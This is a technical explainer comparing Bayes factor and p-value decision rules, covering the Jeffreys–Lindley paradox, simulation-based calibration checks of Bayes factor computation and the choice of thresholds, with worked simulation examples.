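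This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Dennis Lindley made it famous in 1957, but *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) shows that Jeffreys had derived and explained it repeatedly since 1935. In Lindley's version, the same data reject H0 at the 5% level and give H0 a posterior probability of 95%. Robert calculates that this happens in the running example when z = 1.96 and n = 16,818, if the two hypotheses are equally probable beforehand. If H0 is ten times as probable beforehand, 164 observations are enough.

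The two rules can also lead to opposite decisions. With n = 1,000 and z = 2.1, the p-value is .036, so the researcher rejects H0. BF01 is 3.5, so with k = 3 the researcher decides for H0. This can happen once n reaches 415. At n = 1,000 it happens when |z| is between 1.96 and 2.17, which occurs in 2.0% of data sets if H0 is true and in at most 8.4% if the effect is real, whatever its size.

Robert doubts that the paradox is a statistical problem, because z does not stay at 1.96 as the sample grows. When H0 is true, z keeps varying around zero, but when H0 is false, z increases without limit and both rules eventually lead to H1. A true effect of 0.065 typically gives a z of about 2.1 at n = 1,000, where the two rules disagree. At n = 10,000, it typically gives a z of about 6.5 and a BF10 of more than ten million. But a researcher still has to draw a conclusion from one sample of one size.

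#### The cut-off as the source of the conflict

On one reading, the fault lies with the fixed p-value cut-off. Wagenmakers and Ly illustrate this with an example based on the work of the statistician Jack Good. A bag contains ten balls, some white and some black, and H0 is that five are white. A researcher repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. Drawing 120 white balls in 200 draws, 429 in 780, or 9,690 in 19,000 gives p ≈ .006 in each case. The closest alternative to H0 is that six balls are white. The first result is 56 times as probable under this alternative as under H0, and the second is about equally probable under both. The third, in which the proportion of white draws is .51, is overwhelmingly more probable under H0. Rejecting H0 in the third case would clearly be a mistake, although the p-value is the same.

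Jeffreys also argued from error rates. If H0 is true in half of all cases and real effects follow the analysis prior, the researcher makes the fewest mistakes by choosing whichever hypothesis the Bayes factor favours, with a threshold of 1. At n = 10,000 in the running example, the false-rejection rate and the rate of missed effects add up to 2.7% under this rule and 6.6% under the p-value rule. Jeffreys argued that, for any fixed distribution of effects, the best cut-off on z rises with n, so a constant cut-off cannot be best at every n. He didn't claim that real effects follow any particular prior.

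Frequentists can accept this without using Bayes factors. With a very large sample, power is high for all but tiny effects, so it makes sense to give up some power for fewer false rejections. Wagenmakers and Ly report that Egon Pearson, one of the founders of the theory of error rates, called this strategy "quite legitimate". But researchers seldom adjust the cut-off in practice. *Generalized Jeffreys's approximate objective Bayes factor* (2025) reports that 75% of a random sample of 52 clinical trial protocols explicitly set a cut-off of .05 or higher. It also proposes treating a trial finding as a possible false rejection if p is at most .05 but the Bayes factor favours H0.

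Researchers can also keep the p-value and adjust its interpretation. *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers, 2026) shows how to approximate a Bayes factor from the p-value and the effective sample size alone. The approximation assumes a prior with as much information as one observation, as in the running example. The usual verbal labels for p-values match those for Bayes factors only at an effective sample size of about 8. In larger samples, the same p-value is weaker evidence than its label suggests.

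#### The prior as the source of the conflict

The other reading is that the analysis prior is at fault. Robert notes that the formula for the Bayes factor stays the same if n stands for the width of the prior instead of the sample size. A single observation with z = 1.96 gives a BF10 of 0.07 if the prior variance is 10,000 times the variance of the observation. The researcher has collected no extra data, but H1 has become so vague that it predicts nothing well. Robert concludes that a researcher who has no idea how large the effect might be under H1 should not expect the data to favour H1.

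For the data set with n = 1,000 and z = 2.1, the prior standard deviation determines which hypothesis the Bayes factor favours. A standard deviation of 1 gives a BF01 of 3.5, in favour of H0, while 0.1 gives a BF10 of 2.2, in favour of H1. The switch occurs at about 0.28. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) argues that this is more troubling than ordinary sensitivity to the prior, because two analysts with the same data and the same kind of prior can reach opposite conclusions.

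Whether H0 is the better conclusion at z = 2.1 therefore depends on which effect sizes are realistic. Suppose we simulate equal numbers of data sets with and without an effect at n = 1,000 and keep only those where the rules contradict each other. If the effects are drawn from the analysis prior, data sets without an effect outnumber those with one by 3.8 to 1, so the Bayes factor rule is usually right. If the effect is always 0.065, data sets with an effect outnumber those without by 4.2 to 1, so the p-value rule is usually right.

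Maurice Bartlett, an early critic of Lindley, suggested making the prior narrower for larger samples, since researchers who expect small effects tend to collect more data. Wagenmakers and Ly object that H1 would resemble H0 more and more as n grew, so no amount of data could give H0 convincing support. Researchers also collect large samples for other reasons, such as generous funding or cheap online surveys.

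Some statisticians object to H0 instead, because they think no effect is ever exactly zero. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, replies that particle physicists often believe a null hypothesis holds far more precisely than they can measure. The objection would not remove the paradox anyway, since Wagenmakers and Ly show that it also arises when H0 allows a narrow range of effects around zero, as long as H1 allows a wider one.

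Changing the prior can change whether a result like z = 2.1 counts for or against H0, but it can't make that result strong evidence for an effect. Among all normal priors centred on zero, the most favourable to H1 has a standard deviation of about 0.06 at n = 1,000 and gives a BF10 of only 2.6. Bayarri and colleagues show that, for a much broader class of priors, a p-value of .05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of at most about 2.5 in favour of H1, whatever the sample size.

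## Checking that the Bayes factors are computed correctly

For most real experiments, the Bayes factor has no exact formula like the one in the running example. When an experimenter measures each person several times, the usual analysis is a hierarchical model, in which every person has their own average and their own effect, both drawn from a population distribution. With only 15 people, such a model can have 36 unknown parameters, and its marginal likelihood is the average of the likelihood over all of them at once. Researchers have to approximate this average by computer.

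A program usually starts by drawing thousands of parameter values from the posterior distribution, which is the distribution of the parameters given the data. A method called bridge sampling then estimates the marginal likelihood by comparing these draws with draws from a simpler distribution whose density has a known formula. Schad and colleagues warn that repeated runs on the same data can give similar estimates that are all wrong, because bridge sampling has no strong guarantee of accuracy for complex models.

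Errors in computing the Bayes factor carry over into the error rates of the decision rule. Suppose a program for the running example returned Bayes factors twice as large as they should be. With n = 100 and k = 3, the simulated false-rejection rate would be 1.9% instead of 0.9%, and the share of null data sets that lead to H0 would fall from 88% to 69%. The researcher would then blame the Bayes factor rule for the effects of a programming mistake. Such mistakes do happen. In a review by Tsukamura and Okada, cited in *Simulation-based validation of Bayes factor computation* (Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner, 2025), nine of 21 models with truncated distributions left out a constant that bridge sampling needs.

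In this literature, "calibration" can mean either checking that the computed posterior probabilities are correct or measuring how often a decision rule is wrong and adjusting its threshold. Correct computation doesn't guarantee a good rule. In the running example, every Bayes factor is exact, but the rule still often supports H0 when the true effect is small. The same simulations can often serve both purposes, but the researcher should check the computation before counting decisions.

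### Comparing the average posterior probability with the prior

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues introduced simulation-based calibration (SBC) in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018), as a general test of programs that draw from posterior distributions. Schad and colleagues adapted the idea to Bayes factors. Their version, now known as marginal SBC, has five steps:

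1. Choose H0 or H1 at random, according to their prior probabilities.
2. Draw all the parameters from the priors that the analysis uses for that hypothesis.
3. Generate a data set from these parameters.
4. Compute BF10 with the program under test, and combine it with the prior odds to get the posterior probability of H1.
5. Repeat many times and compare the average posterior probability with the prior probability.

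If the program is correct, the two agree apart from Monte Carlo error. To see why, let π be the prior probability of H1, and let f1(x) and f0(x) be the densities of a data set x under each hypothesis, averaged over the priors. The simulated data sets then have density

f(x) = π f1(x) + (1 − π) f0(x),

and the correct posterior probability of H1 is π f1(x)/f(x). Its average over the simulated data sets is

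∫ [π f1(x)/f(x)] f(x) dx = π ∫ f1(x) dx = π.

The derivation holds only if the design prior, used to simulate the data, is the same as the analysis prior, used to compute the Bayes factors. A simulation with one fixed effect size would therefore generally fail the check even if the program were correct.

Schad and colleagues tried the method on a simulated response-time experiment with 15 people, two conditions and two measurements per condition. They generated 500 data sets, with H0 and H1 equally probable, and computed each Bayes factor by bridge sampling. The average posterior probability of H1 was 49.9%, with a 95% interval from 45.5% to 54.3%. This is consistent with the 50% expected from accurate Bayes factors, but the check could have missed a bias of a few percentage points.

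They then repeated the test on simulated data in which the effect still varied between people, but fitted models that assumed it was the same for everyone. The average rose to 58.6%. Among data sets generated under H0, the average posterior probability of H1 was 34%, compared with 27% for the correct models. If several people happen to have large effects in the same direction, a model without individual differences can explain them only by an effect in the whole population.

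In this case the fault was in the fitted models, not in bridge sampling. Simulation-based calibration found it because the simulated data included variation between people that the models left out. The method can't show whether a model fits real data. If the simulation had also left out this variation, the Bayes factors would have passed the check and still been misleading for real people, who do differ.

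### Errors that leave the average unchanged

Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner use a very small example to show what marginal SBC misses. The data are a single observation, either 0 or 1. It is 1 with probability 20% under H0 and 80% under H1, and the two hypotheses are equally probable beforehand, so half of all simulated observations are 1. The table compares a correct program with three faulty ones.

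| Program | BF10 if the observation is 1 | BF10 if it is 0 | Posterior probability of H1 (1 / 0) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 1/4 | 80% / 20% | 50% |
| Doubles the Bayes factor | 8 | 1/2 | 89% / 33% | 61% |
| Inverts the Bayes factor | 1/4 | 4 | 20% / 80% | 50% |
| Ignores the data | 1 | 1 | 50% / 50% | 50% |

Marginal SBC detects the doubling but misses the inversion and the program that always returns the prior. A programmer could easily cause the inversion by swapping the two hypotheses.

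A calibration plot detects the inversion. The researcher groups the simulated data sets by their computed posterior probability of H1. A share q of the data sets given probability q should come from H1, so a plot of this share against q should follow the diagonal. In the example, 20% of the observations equal to 0 come from H1, but the program that inverts the Bayes factor gives them a probability of 80%, so their point lies far from the diagonal.

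The program that ignores the data still passes, because it gives every data set a 50% probability of coming from H1, and half of them do. A Bayes factor that is always 1 would be hard to overlook, but a program that uses only half of the observations also passes, since its probabilities are correct given the half it uses. In the running example with n = 100 and k = 3, using only half of the observations would reduce the simulated power for an effect of 0.2 from 27% to 14%.

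Conditional SBC, which is closer to the original method of Talts and colleagues, can detect this kind of error. For each simulated data set, the program draws, say, 99 values of a parameter from its computed posterior, and the researcher counts how many are below the true value. Given the data, the true value follows the correct posterior distribution. If the computed posterior is correct, the true value is therefore like one more draw from it, and all counts from 0 to 99 should be equally common across the simulations.

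To apply this to Bayes factors, the researcher makes each posterior draw include a hypothesis and its parameters. Ranking only the hypothesis, with ties broken at random, doesn't help, because this is equivalent to checking the calibration plot, as Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner prove. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) solve this by instead ranking a quantity that also depends on the data, such as the likelihood. In the example with one observation, the true hypothesis has the higher likelihood in 80% of runs. The program that ignores the data draws the hypothesis with the higher likelihood only 50% of the time, so the likelihood of the true hypothesis ranks high too often.

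The smaller the error, the more simulations this test needs to detect it. In a simple normal model, Modrák, Moon and colleagues needed only a handful of simulated data sets to detect a program that always returned the prior. When the program instead ignored one of 20 observations, testing with the likelihood of the whole data set showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations.

### Bridge sampling in three common designs

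*How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?* (Schad and Modrák, 2024) applies marginal SBC and calibration plots to three designs from psychology, with 200 simulations for each effect tested. In some designs, the effects vary between people and also between items, such as the sentences in a reading experiment.

| Design | Observations | Prior probability of H1 | Simulations with a warning |
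|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors, effects vary between people | 200 | 50% | 20% |
| One factor, effects vary between people and items | 672 | 20% | 3% |
| Two factors, effects vary between people and items | 128 | 20% | 37% |

When the bridge sampling software can't estimate a marginal likelihood within its limit of iterations, it warns that the estimate "might be more variable than usual".

The Bayes factors were accurate when there was no warning. The one unclear case was the interaction (whether the effect of one factor depends on the other) in the design with 128 observations. The result was inconclusive after 200 simulations, but 1,000 simulations gave good evidence of no bias.

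Bayes factors computed with a warning were noisy and often biased. For the same interaction, the average posterior probability of H1 was too high when its prior probability was 20% and too low when it was 80%. Schad and Modrák attribute this to large random errors in the marginal likelihoods, which pull the average towards 50% whatever the prior. If the prior is already 50%, the average can be correct despite these errors. This probably explains why marginal SBC showed no clear bias among the data sets with warnings in the 200-observation design, even though their calibration plots were visibly off. Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner likewise found that when they deliberately added noise to correct Bayes factors, checking the average generally didn't detect the noise, but the calibration plot revealed it fairly quickly.

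The standard checks on the posterior draws gave almost no sign of these problems. With four times as many draws, warnings for the interaction fell only from 37% to 32.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Schad and Modrák advise researchers not to report a Bayes factor that comes with a warning, and to try reformulating the model or using another method.

A simulation that compares decision rules needs a policy for data sets that produce a bridge sampling warning. In the design with 128 observations, these were 35% of the data sets generated under H0 and 46% of those generated with a real effect. If the researcher drops them, the error rates describe only the data sets that bridge sampling can handle. Counting them as inconclusive keeps them in the total and is closer to what a careful researcher would do with real data.

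### False alarms and the cost of checking

A check can fail even when the Bayes factors are computed correctly. Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner report that by far the most common cause of failed checks in their own work was a mismatch between the simulation code and the models. Such a mismatch is hard to avoid with the default Bayesian t-test, because its prior for the variance of the data is "improper": its total probability is infinite, so it can't be sampled from.

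Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner tried the natural workaround of simulating with a standard deviation of 1. The overall calibration plot looked fine, but the posterior probability of H1 was too low for data sets with a large observed standard deviation and too high for the others. They fixed this by first fitting the model to two observations, −1 and 1, and using the resulting posterior as the prior for the simulation. The t-test then passed every check in 50,000 simulations.

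They recommend at least several hundred simulations, and thousands if high precision matters. This can be slow, because each simulation requires fitting two models. Schad and colleagues suggest running the check once for a research programme whose experiments have similar designs. For standard models where little is at stake, Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner consider it safe to rely on the two widely used R packages they tested, bridgesampling and BayesFactor, without further checks.

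### Checking the average Bayes factor

Sekulovski, Marsman and Wagenmakers (2024), in *A Good check on the Bayes factor*, propose a different test. It uses a theorem that Jack Good attributed to Alan Turing: the average Bayes factor in favour of the false hypothesis is exactly 1. If H1 is true, the average of BF01 is

∫ [f0(x)/f1(x)] f1(x) dx = ∫ f0(x) dx = 1.

The researcher draws parameters from the priors under H1, generates many data sets, computes BF01 for each and checks whether the average is close to 1. In one example, with three groups of 50 people and 200,000 simulated data sets, the average settled near 1. When Sekulovski and colleagues used a wider prior in the analysis than in the simulation, the average settled at about 3.2.

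They recommend checking that BF01 averages 1 over data sets simulated under H1, because this average converges much faster than the average of BF10 under H0. In the running example with n = 100, BF01 can never exceed about 10, and 10,000 data sets from H1 give an average with a standard error of only 0.025. The average of BF10 under H0 should also be 1, but about 65% of it comes from data sets with |z| above 4.5, and 10,000 null data sets usually contain none. Even a correct program would therefore usually give an average far below 1.

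In the example with one observation, the check detects the inverted Bayes factor, whose average is 3.25 instead of 1. It misses the program that ignores the data, because a Bayes factor that is always 1 also averages 1.

Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner consider the check rarely useful in its present form. It has no formal rule for how far from 1 the average may be. For many models, a few rare, huge Bayes factors can dominate the average, so an average below 1 is only weak evidence of an error. They also point out that both examples in the paper held some parameters constant instead of drawing them from their priors. The Bayes factors should therefore have been at least slightly wrong, but they passed the check.

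## A worked comparison on a realistic experiment

Schad and colleagues also used the 500 simulated experiments from their first calibration check to compare decision rules. The average posterior probability in these experiments was close to the correct 50%, so there was no sign that faulty Bayes factors had distorted the comparison. The figures below come from the 2021 preprint of their paper, which *Psychological Methods* published in 2023.

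### The experiment

Fifteen people respond to something on a screen twice in each of two conditions, which gives 60 response times. The researcher wants to know whether the condition changes the response time. Under H0, the average effect in the population is zero, but some people can still be faster in one condition and some in the other.

The simulation works with the logarithm of the response time. A person's typical value is a baseline plus b in one condition and minus b in the other, where b is the effect. The parameters come from these priors:

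- the average baseline is normal with mean 6, which corresponds to 403 milliseconds, and standard deviation 0.5;
- the average effect b is zero under H0, and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under H1;
- the standard deviation of the effect between people comes from the positive half of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.5, and so does that of the baseline;
- the standard deviation of the remaining noise comes from the positive half of a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5.

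These effects are very large. Half of the values of b drawn under H1 are above 0.67 or below −0.67. At b = 0.67, a typical response takes about 205 milliseconds in one condition and 790 in the other.

The computer simulated 245 experiments under H0 and 255 under H1. Schad and colleagues computed BF10 for each data set and also fitted a mixed model, the frequentist counterpart of a hierarchical model, to get a p-value. Their counts for the Bayes factor rules leave out two of the data sets with a real effect, too few to change the rates noticeably.

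### The verdicts

Schad and colleagues compared three rules. The first is the three-way Bayes factor rule with k = 10. The second is to choose the hypothesis with the higher posterior probability. Because the two hypotheses had equal prior probability, this means choosing H1 whenever BF10 is above 1. The third is the p-value rule with the usual cut-off of .05.

| Rule | H0 true | Real effect |
|---|---|---|
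| BF10 with thresholds 10 and 1/10 | H1: 0%, neither: 87%, H0: 13% | H1: 48%, neither: 52%, H0: 0% |
| More probable hypothesis | H1: 9%, H0: 91% | H1: 67%, H0: 33% |
| p below .05 | H1: 3%, not rejected: 97% | H1: 59%, not rejected: 41% |

The three-way rule produced no wrong decisions, but it left most experiments undecided. Choosing the more probable hypothesis detected the most real effects and led to the most false rejections.

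These figures don't show that any of the rules is better. Power rises from 48% to 59% to 67% as the false-rejection rate rises from 0% to 3% to 9%. A researcher can make this trade with a single rule by moving its threshold. Lowering the Bayes factor threshold for H1 from 10 to 1 turns the first rule's decisions for H1 into the second's, which adds 19 percentage points to power and 9 to the false-rejection rate. To rank the p-value against the Bayes factor, a researcher would have to give both rules the same false-rejection rate or decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

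The false-rejection rates are also less precise than they look. Zero errors in 245 null data sets is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. For the p-value rule, 3% of 245 is seven or eight false rejections, which gives a 95% interval for the true rate of about 1.5% to 6%. That interval includes the 5% that the cut-off is meant to give, so the result is not evidence that the mixed model was unusually cautious.

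Counting errors is an inefficient way to estimate such a low rate. When the design and analysis priors are the same, as they are here, the researcher can instead average BF01 over the data sets generated under H1, replacing it with zero wherever BF10 is below k. This average estimates the false-rejection rate because multiplying the density of a data set under H1 by its BF01 gives its density under H0. For k = 10, this method needs at most a tenth as many runs as counting errors to reach the same precision, but it requires accurate Bayes factors.

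### How many decisions for H1 were wrong

The 0% and 9% for the two Bayesian rules are false-rejection rates, like the 3% for the p-value rule, although Schad and colleagues call the first two "false discovery rates". A false discovery rate is the share of decisions for H1 that were wrong, which can be calculated from the same simulation. Choosing the more probable hypothesis led to 193 decisions for H1, of which 23 (12%) were wrong. For the p-value rule, the share is 3/(3 + 59), or about 5%. The three-way rule led to 121 decisions for H1, all correct.

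These shares apply only where half of all tested effects are real. The second column below assumes that one in ten is.

| Rule for deciding for H1 | Half of effects real | One in ten real |
|---|---|---|
| BF10 at least 10 | 0% | 0% |
| p below .05 | 5% | 31% |
| BF10 above 1 | 12% | 56% |

The zeros in the first row need the same caution as before. If the true false-rejection rate were 1.2%, the false discovery rate would be about 2.5% in the first column and 19% in the second. If the p-value rule's true false-rejection rate is 5%, its false discovery rates are 8% and 43%, respectively.

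The 56% in the bottom row results from using a threshold that suits even prior odds in a field where most effects don't exist. A researcher who knew that only one in ten effects was real would start with prior odds of 1 to 9, so H1 would become the more probable hypothesis only when BF10 exceeded 9. Choosing the more probable hypothesis would then lead to almost the same decisions for H1 as a threshold of 10.

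### What the third verdict added

With Bayes factor thresholds of 10 and 1/10, the researcher correctly decides for H0 in 13% of the null data sets, or about 32 of them. The p-value rule cannot decide for H0, so it groups these 32 with all the other non-significant data sets, which include 41% of the data sets with a real effect.

Choosing the more probable hypothesis is also a Bayesian rule, but it doesn't separate evidence for H0 from inconclusive data either. A researcher using it decides for H0 whether BF10 is 0.9 or 0.01. In these simulations, it led to 305 decisions for H0, of which 83 (27%) were wrong. A Bayes factor rule therefore needs two thresholds with a gap between them to separate the two cases.

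Combining the counts for the two Bayesian rules shows where the data sets fell:

| BF10 | H0 true | Real effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 or less | about 32 | 0 |
| Between 1/10 and 1 | about 190 | 83 |
| Between 1 and 10 | 23 | 49 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 121 |

The two middle rows contain both null data sets and data sets with an effect. Null data sets outnumbered those with an effect by only 2.3 to 1 when BF10 was between 1/10 and 1. Data sets with an effect outnumbered null ones by 2.1 to 1 when BF10 was between 1 and 10. The three-way rule leaves all 345 of these data sets undecided, and its decisions on the remaining 153 were all correct.

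One of the 32 successes may be an artefact. Schad and colleagues mention a null data set whose Bayes factor was practically zero because bridge sampling had not converged. Code that checks only whether BF10 is below 1/10 would count this failure as support for H0. One data set hardly matters here, but many failed computations could make a simulation's rate of support for H0 badly wrong.

### Why the experiment seldom supported H0

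A support rate of 13% may seem low for 60 response times, but the number of responses matters less than the differences between people. A typical draw from the priors gives a standard deviation of 1.0 for the effect between people and 0.34 for the noise. The standard error of the average effect is then

√[(1.0² + 0.34²/4)/15] = 0.26.

Measurement noise contributes very little to the standard error, which would still round to 0.26 even with unlimited measurements per person. The researcher would need more people to reduce it.

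The formulas of the running example apply approximately if n is the squared ratio of the effect's prior standard deviation to its standard error. Here that is (1/0.26)², or between 14 and 15, so a typical simulated experiment is about as informative, relative to its prior, as 14 observations in the running example. Supporting H0 with k = 10 takes at least 99 observations. The standard error would therefore have to be about 0.1 or less, which requires people to respond to the condition in nearly the same way.

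Averaging the formulas over the priors for the two standard deviations gives rates close to the simulated ones:

| Rate | Simulation | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| BF10 at least 10, H0 true | 0% | 0.4% |
| BF10 at least 10, real effect | 48% | 48% |
| BF10 above 1, H0 true | 9% | 10% |
| BF10 above 1, real effect | 67% | 67% |
| BF10 at most 1/10, H0 true | 13% | 10% |

The approximation treats the variation between people as known, so it is only a rough check, but it suggests that the simulation produced no false rejections at k = 10 partly by luck. If the true rate were 0.4%, 245 null data sets would produce about one false rejection on average, and none a little more than a third of the time.

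With a lower threshold of k = 3, the researcher would support a true H0 in roughly 45% of experiments instead of 10%. But about 8% of the experiments with a real effect would then give misleading evidence for H0.

### Large effects and a matching prior

Schad and colleagues describe this as a small data set with rather strong effects. Many effects in experimental psychology are far smaller. They cite a meta-analysis of one effect in sentence reading that found an average difference of 22 milliseconds, which corresponds to a b of about 0.027. Only about 2% of the effects the simulation drew under H1 were that small or smaller.

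The simulation also favours the Bayes factor, because the analysis prior is the distribution that generated the effects. The absence of misleading evidence for H0 depends on this match. If every real effect had a b of 0.027 and the researcher kept the wide prior, data sets with an effect would look almost the same as data sets without one, and the researcher would support H0 nearly as often as when it is true.

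A second simulation in the preprint uses more realistic effects, following the design of a 2015 reading experiment in Spanish by Lago and colleagues and taking its prior for the effect from the meta-analysis. Schad and colleagues again simulated 500 data sets, this time with a threshold of 5, which they had chosen by assigning values to right and wrong decisions. The false-rejection rate was 3% and power was only 4%. The real data gave a BF10 of about 6.5, above the threshold, but Schad and colleagues calculated from the two rates that such a decision for H1 had a 43% chance of being wrong.

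That 43% is hard to reconcile with accurate Bayes factors. When the data come from the analysis priors, the false-rejection rate can be at most the power divided by the threshold, here 4%/5 = 0.8%. About 250 null data sets should therefore produce at most two false rejections on average, but a rate of 3% means seven or eight, an excess that chance would seldom produce. Another possible cause is random error in bridge sampling, which Schad and Modrák later found in other designs when the software gave a warning. The average posterior probability in this simulation was 50.3%, but when the hypotheses are equally probable, this average can look correct even if the individual Bayes factors are noisy.

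The assumed noise mattered even more than the size of the effect. Schad and colleagues repeated the second simulation with priors based on what they had learned from the real data. The average effect hardly changed, but the new priors constrained the variation between people, between sentences and between single responses much more tightly. With a threshold of 4, power rose from 4% to 45%, and the false-rejection rate was 5%. They point out that researchers shouldn't normally reuse data this way, and did it only to show what more informative priors would change. A researcher planning a similar experiment could get such information from earlier studies.

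## Choosing thresholds: equal false-rejection rates or stated costs

The rules in the case study had different false-rejection rates, so comparing their power does not show which is better. A researcher can compare such rules fairly by matching their false-rejection rates, or by assigning a cost to each kind of mistake and finding the threshold with the lowest total cost.

### Power at equal false-rejection rates

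In the running example, every p-value cut-off corresponds to a BF10 cut-off when n is fixed. These are matching cut-offs for n = 100, with their power when the true effect is 0.2. The false-rejection rate equals the p-value cut-off.

| Decide for H1 if p is below | Same as BF10 above | Power |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | 0.38 | 64% |
| .05 | 0.67 | 52% |
| .01 | 2.7 | 28% |
| .005 | 4.9 | 21% |
| .001 | 21 | 10% |

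Plotting power against the false-rejection rate gives the same curve for both statistics. The rules p < .05 and BF10 ≥ 3 are two points on that curve.

The 0.67 in the second row looks odd, because a Bayes factor of 0.67 favours H0 by 3 to 2. The 2016 blog post *For a Type 1 error rate of 5%* reports a similarly surprising result with the default Bayesian t-test. In 10,000 simulated null experiments with 75 people per group, 95% of the Bayes factors were below 0.997. A threshold of 1 therefore gave a false-rejection rate of about 5%, compared with 1.1% for a threshold of 3 and 0.15% for a threshold of 20. For a true effect of 0.3, the threshold of 1 had a power of 46%, close to the 45% of an ordinary t-test at the 5% level.

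The cut-off is so low because H1 predicts null data badly. When H0 is true, the sample effect is usually near zero, but the default prior puts much of its probability on large effects. Most null data sets therefore give a BF10 far below 1. In the running example with n = 100, half of them give less than about 0.12, and only one in 20 gives more than 0.67. According to the post, the threshold of 1 is not generally equivalent to p = .05, because the matching value depends on the prior and the sample size.

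A researcher who decides for H1 at a Bayes factor of 0.67 is using the Bayes factor only to rank data sets. As evidence, a Bayes factor of 0.67 favors H0, which has a probability of 60% if the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand. The matched comparison therefore shows how well each statistic ranks data sets, but it doesn't justify the low threshold.

### Two simulation studies

Witt, in *Insights into Criteria for Statistical Significance from Signal Detection Analysis*, compared whole curves of power against false-rejection rate. Signal detection analysis measures how well an observer, or here a statistic, tells signals from noise. Its main measure is the area under this curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen data set with an effect ranks above a randomly chosen null data set. An area of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

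Witt simulated t-tests with 64 people per group, which gives 80% power at the 5% level for a standardised effect of 0.5. Each of 100 sets contained ten studies with that effect and ten with no effect. The area under the ROC curve averaged 0.96 and was identical for p-values and Bayes factors in every set. The two measures also had identical areas for one-sample tests, correlations and groups of unequal size. Changing the prior moved a given Bayes factor threshold along the curve without changing the curve. Larger samples increased the average area, from 0.85 at 50% power to 0.99 with 105 people per group.

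Witt also looked for the best threshold, the one whose point on the curve came closest to 100% power and no false rejections. With 64 people per group, p < .10, p < .05 and BF10 > 1 all came closer than p < .005, BF10 > 3 and BF10 > 10. Witt treats this distance as a measure for researchers who mind both errors equally. Strictly, such researchers should minimise the sum of the two error rates, but in this design that leads to almost the same answer. By a normal approximation, a p-value cut-off of about .10 gives the fewest errors, with about 11% of decisions wrong, compared with 12% at .05 and 25% at .005.

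In larger samples, the stricter cut-offs overtook p < .10. BF10 > 1 was the best threshold or close to it at every sample size Witt tried, from 32 to 2,000 people per group. This is an advantage of the Bayes factor, since a researcher can keep one threshold for studies of different sizes. But all the real effects in these simulations had a size of 0.5, and the best threshold could differ for smaller effects.

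Jeon and De Boeck (2017), in *Decision Qualities of Bayes Factor and p Value-Based Hypothesis Testing*, simulated a t-test with two independent groups and an analysis of variance with two random factors, a design in which effects can vary over, for example, both people and test items. In both, the threshold BF10 > 3 was stricter than p < .05 and closer to p < .01, as in the running example at n = 100. *On a generalizable approach for sample size determination in Bayesian t tests* similarly reports that compelling Bayes factors for H1 almost always come with p < .05, but that many significant p-values are not accompanied by a compelling Bayes factor. The paper credits the Bayesian t-test with better control of false positives at conventional levels, though a researcher could get the same control by lowering the p-value cut-off.

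Jeon and De Boeck also found that power curves are flatter when the effects come from the prior than when the researcher fixes them in advance, as the running example also showed. Their other main finding concerns the width of the analysis prior. A wider prior makes the Bayes factor rule more conservative, and both error rates are very sensitive to the width when effects are small. The running example shows the size of this effect for n = 100 and k = 3:

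| Standard deviation of the analysis prior | False-rejection rate | Power at d = 0.2 | Power at d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 35% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 27% | 99.1% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 19% | 98.4% |

All three rows are cut-offs on |z|, so a researcher could reproduce each with a p-value cut-off. But two researchers who both report "BF10 above 3" may have quite different false-rejection rates.

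### When the two statistics rank data sets differently

The curves coincide only when the Bayes factor and the p-value rank data sets in the same order, which they stop doing when the data sets differ in size. For example, z = 1.8 from 50 observations gives a p-value of .072 and a Bayes factor of 0.69, while z = 2.2 from 1,000 observations gives .028 and 0.35. The larger study is therefore stronger evidence against the null by p-value but weaker by Bayes factor.

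Suppose half of a field's studies have 50 observations and half have 1,000. With p < .05, the false-rejection rate is 5% in both groups. A Bayes factor threshold of 0.60 also gives 5% overall, but the rate is 8.5% in the small studies and 1.5% in the large ones. For a true effect of 0.2, the Bayes factor rule has more power, 69% against 65%. The large studies detect such an effect almost every time under either rule, so it makes sense to be strict there and lenient in the small studies. For a true effect of 0.05, the p-value rule has more power, 21% against 15%, because a lenient cut-off now helps more in the large studies.

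The Bayes factor and the p-value can also rank results differently when the prior favours one direction. A two-sided p-value is the same for z = 1.8 and z = −1.8, but with n = 100 and a normal analysis prior with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1, BF10 is 3.5 for the first and 0.10 for the second. If real effects are always positive, using this information increases power. At a 5% false-rejection rate and a true effect of 0.2, a rule that rejects only for large positive values of z has 64% power, while the two-sided rule has 52%. A one-sided p-value would give the same gain. In Witt's simulations, the signed effect size had a slightly larger area under the curve than either the p-value or the Bayes factor, and the advantage disappeared when Witt ignored the sign.

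With several parameters, the prior can also favour some effects over others. For example, two independent effects might each be measured with 100 observations and tested jointly against the null hypothesis that both are zero. The usual test adds the two squared z values, so z values of 2.5 and 0 give p = .044 in either order. If the analysis prior has a standard deviation of 1 for the first effect and 0.1 for the second, BF10 is 1.55 when the first effect has the large z value and 0.34 when the second does.

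### Why no other statistic has more average power

When the two orders differ, the Bayes factor's order is the best possible in one sense. Fowlie (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors*, shows that a cut-off on the Bayes factor has the highest expected power among all rules with the same expected false-rejection rate, where "expected" means averaged over the analysis prior. If H0 has no unknown parameters, as in the running example, the expected false-rejection rate is the ordinary one.

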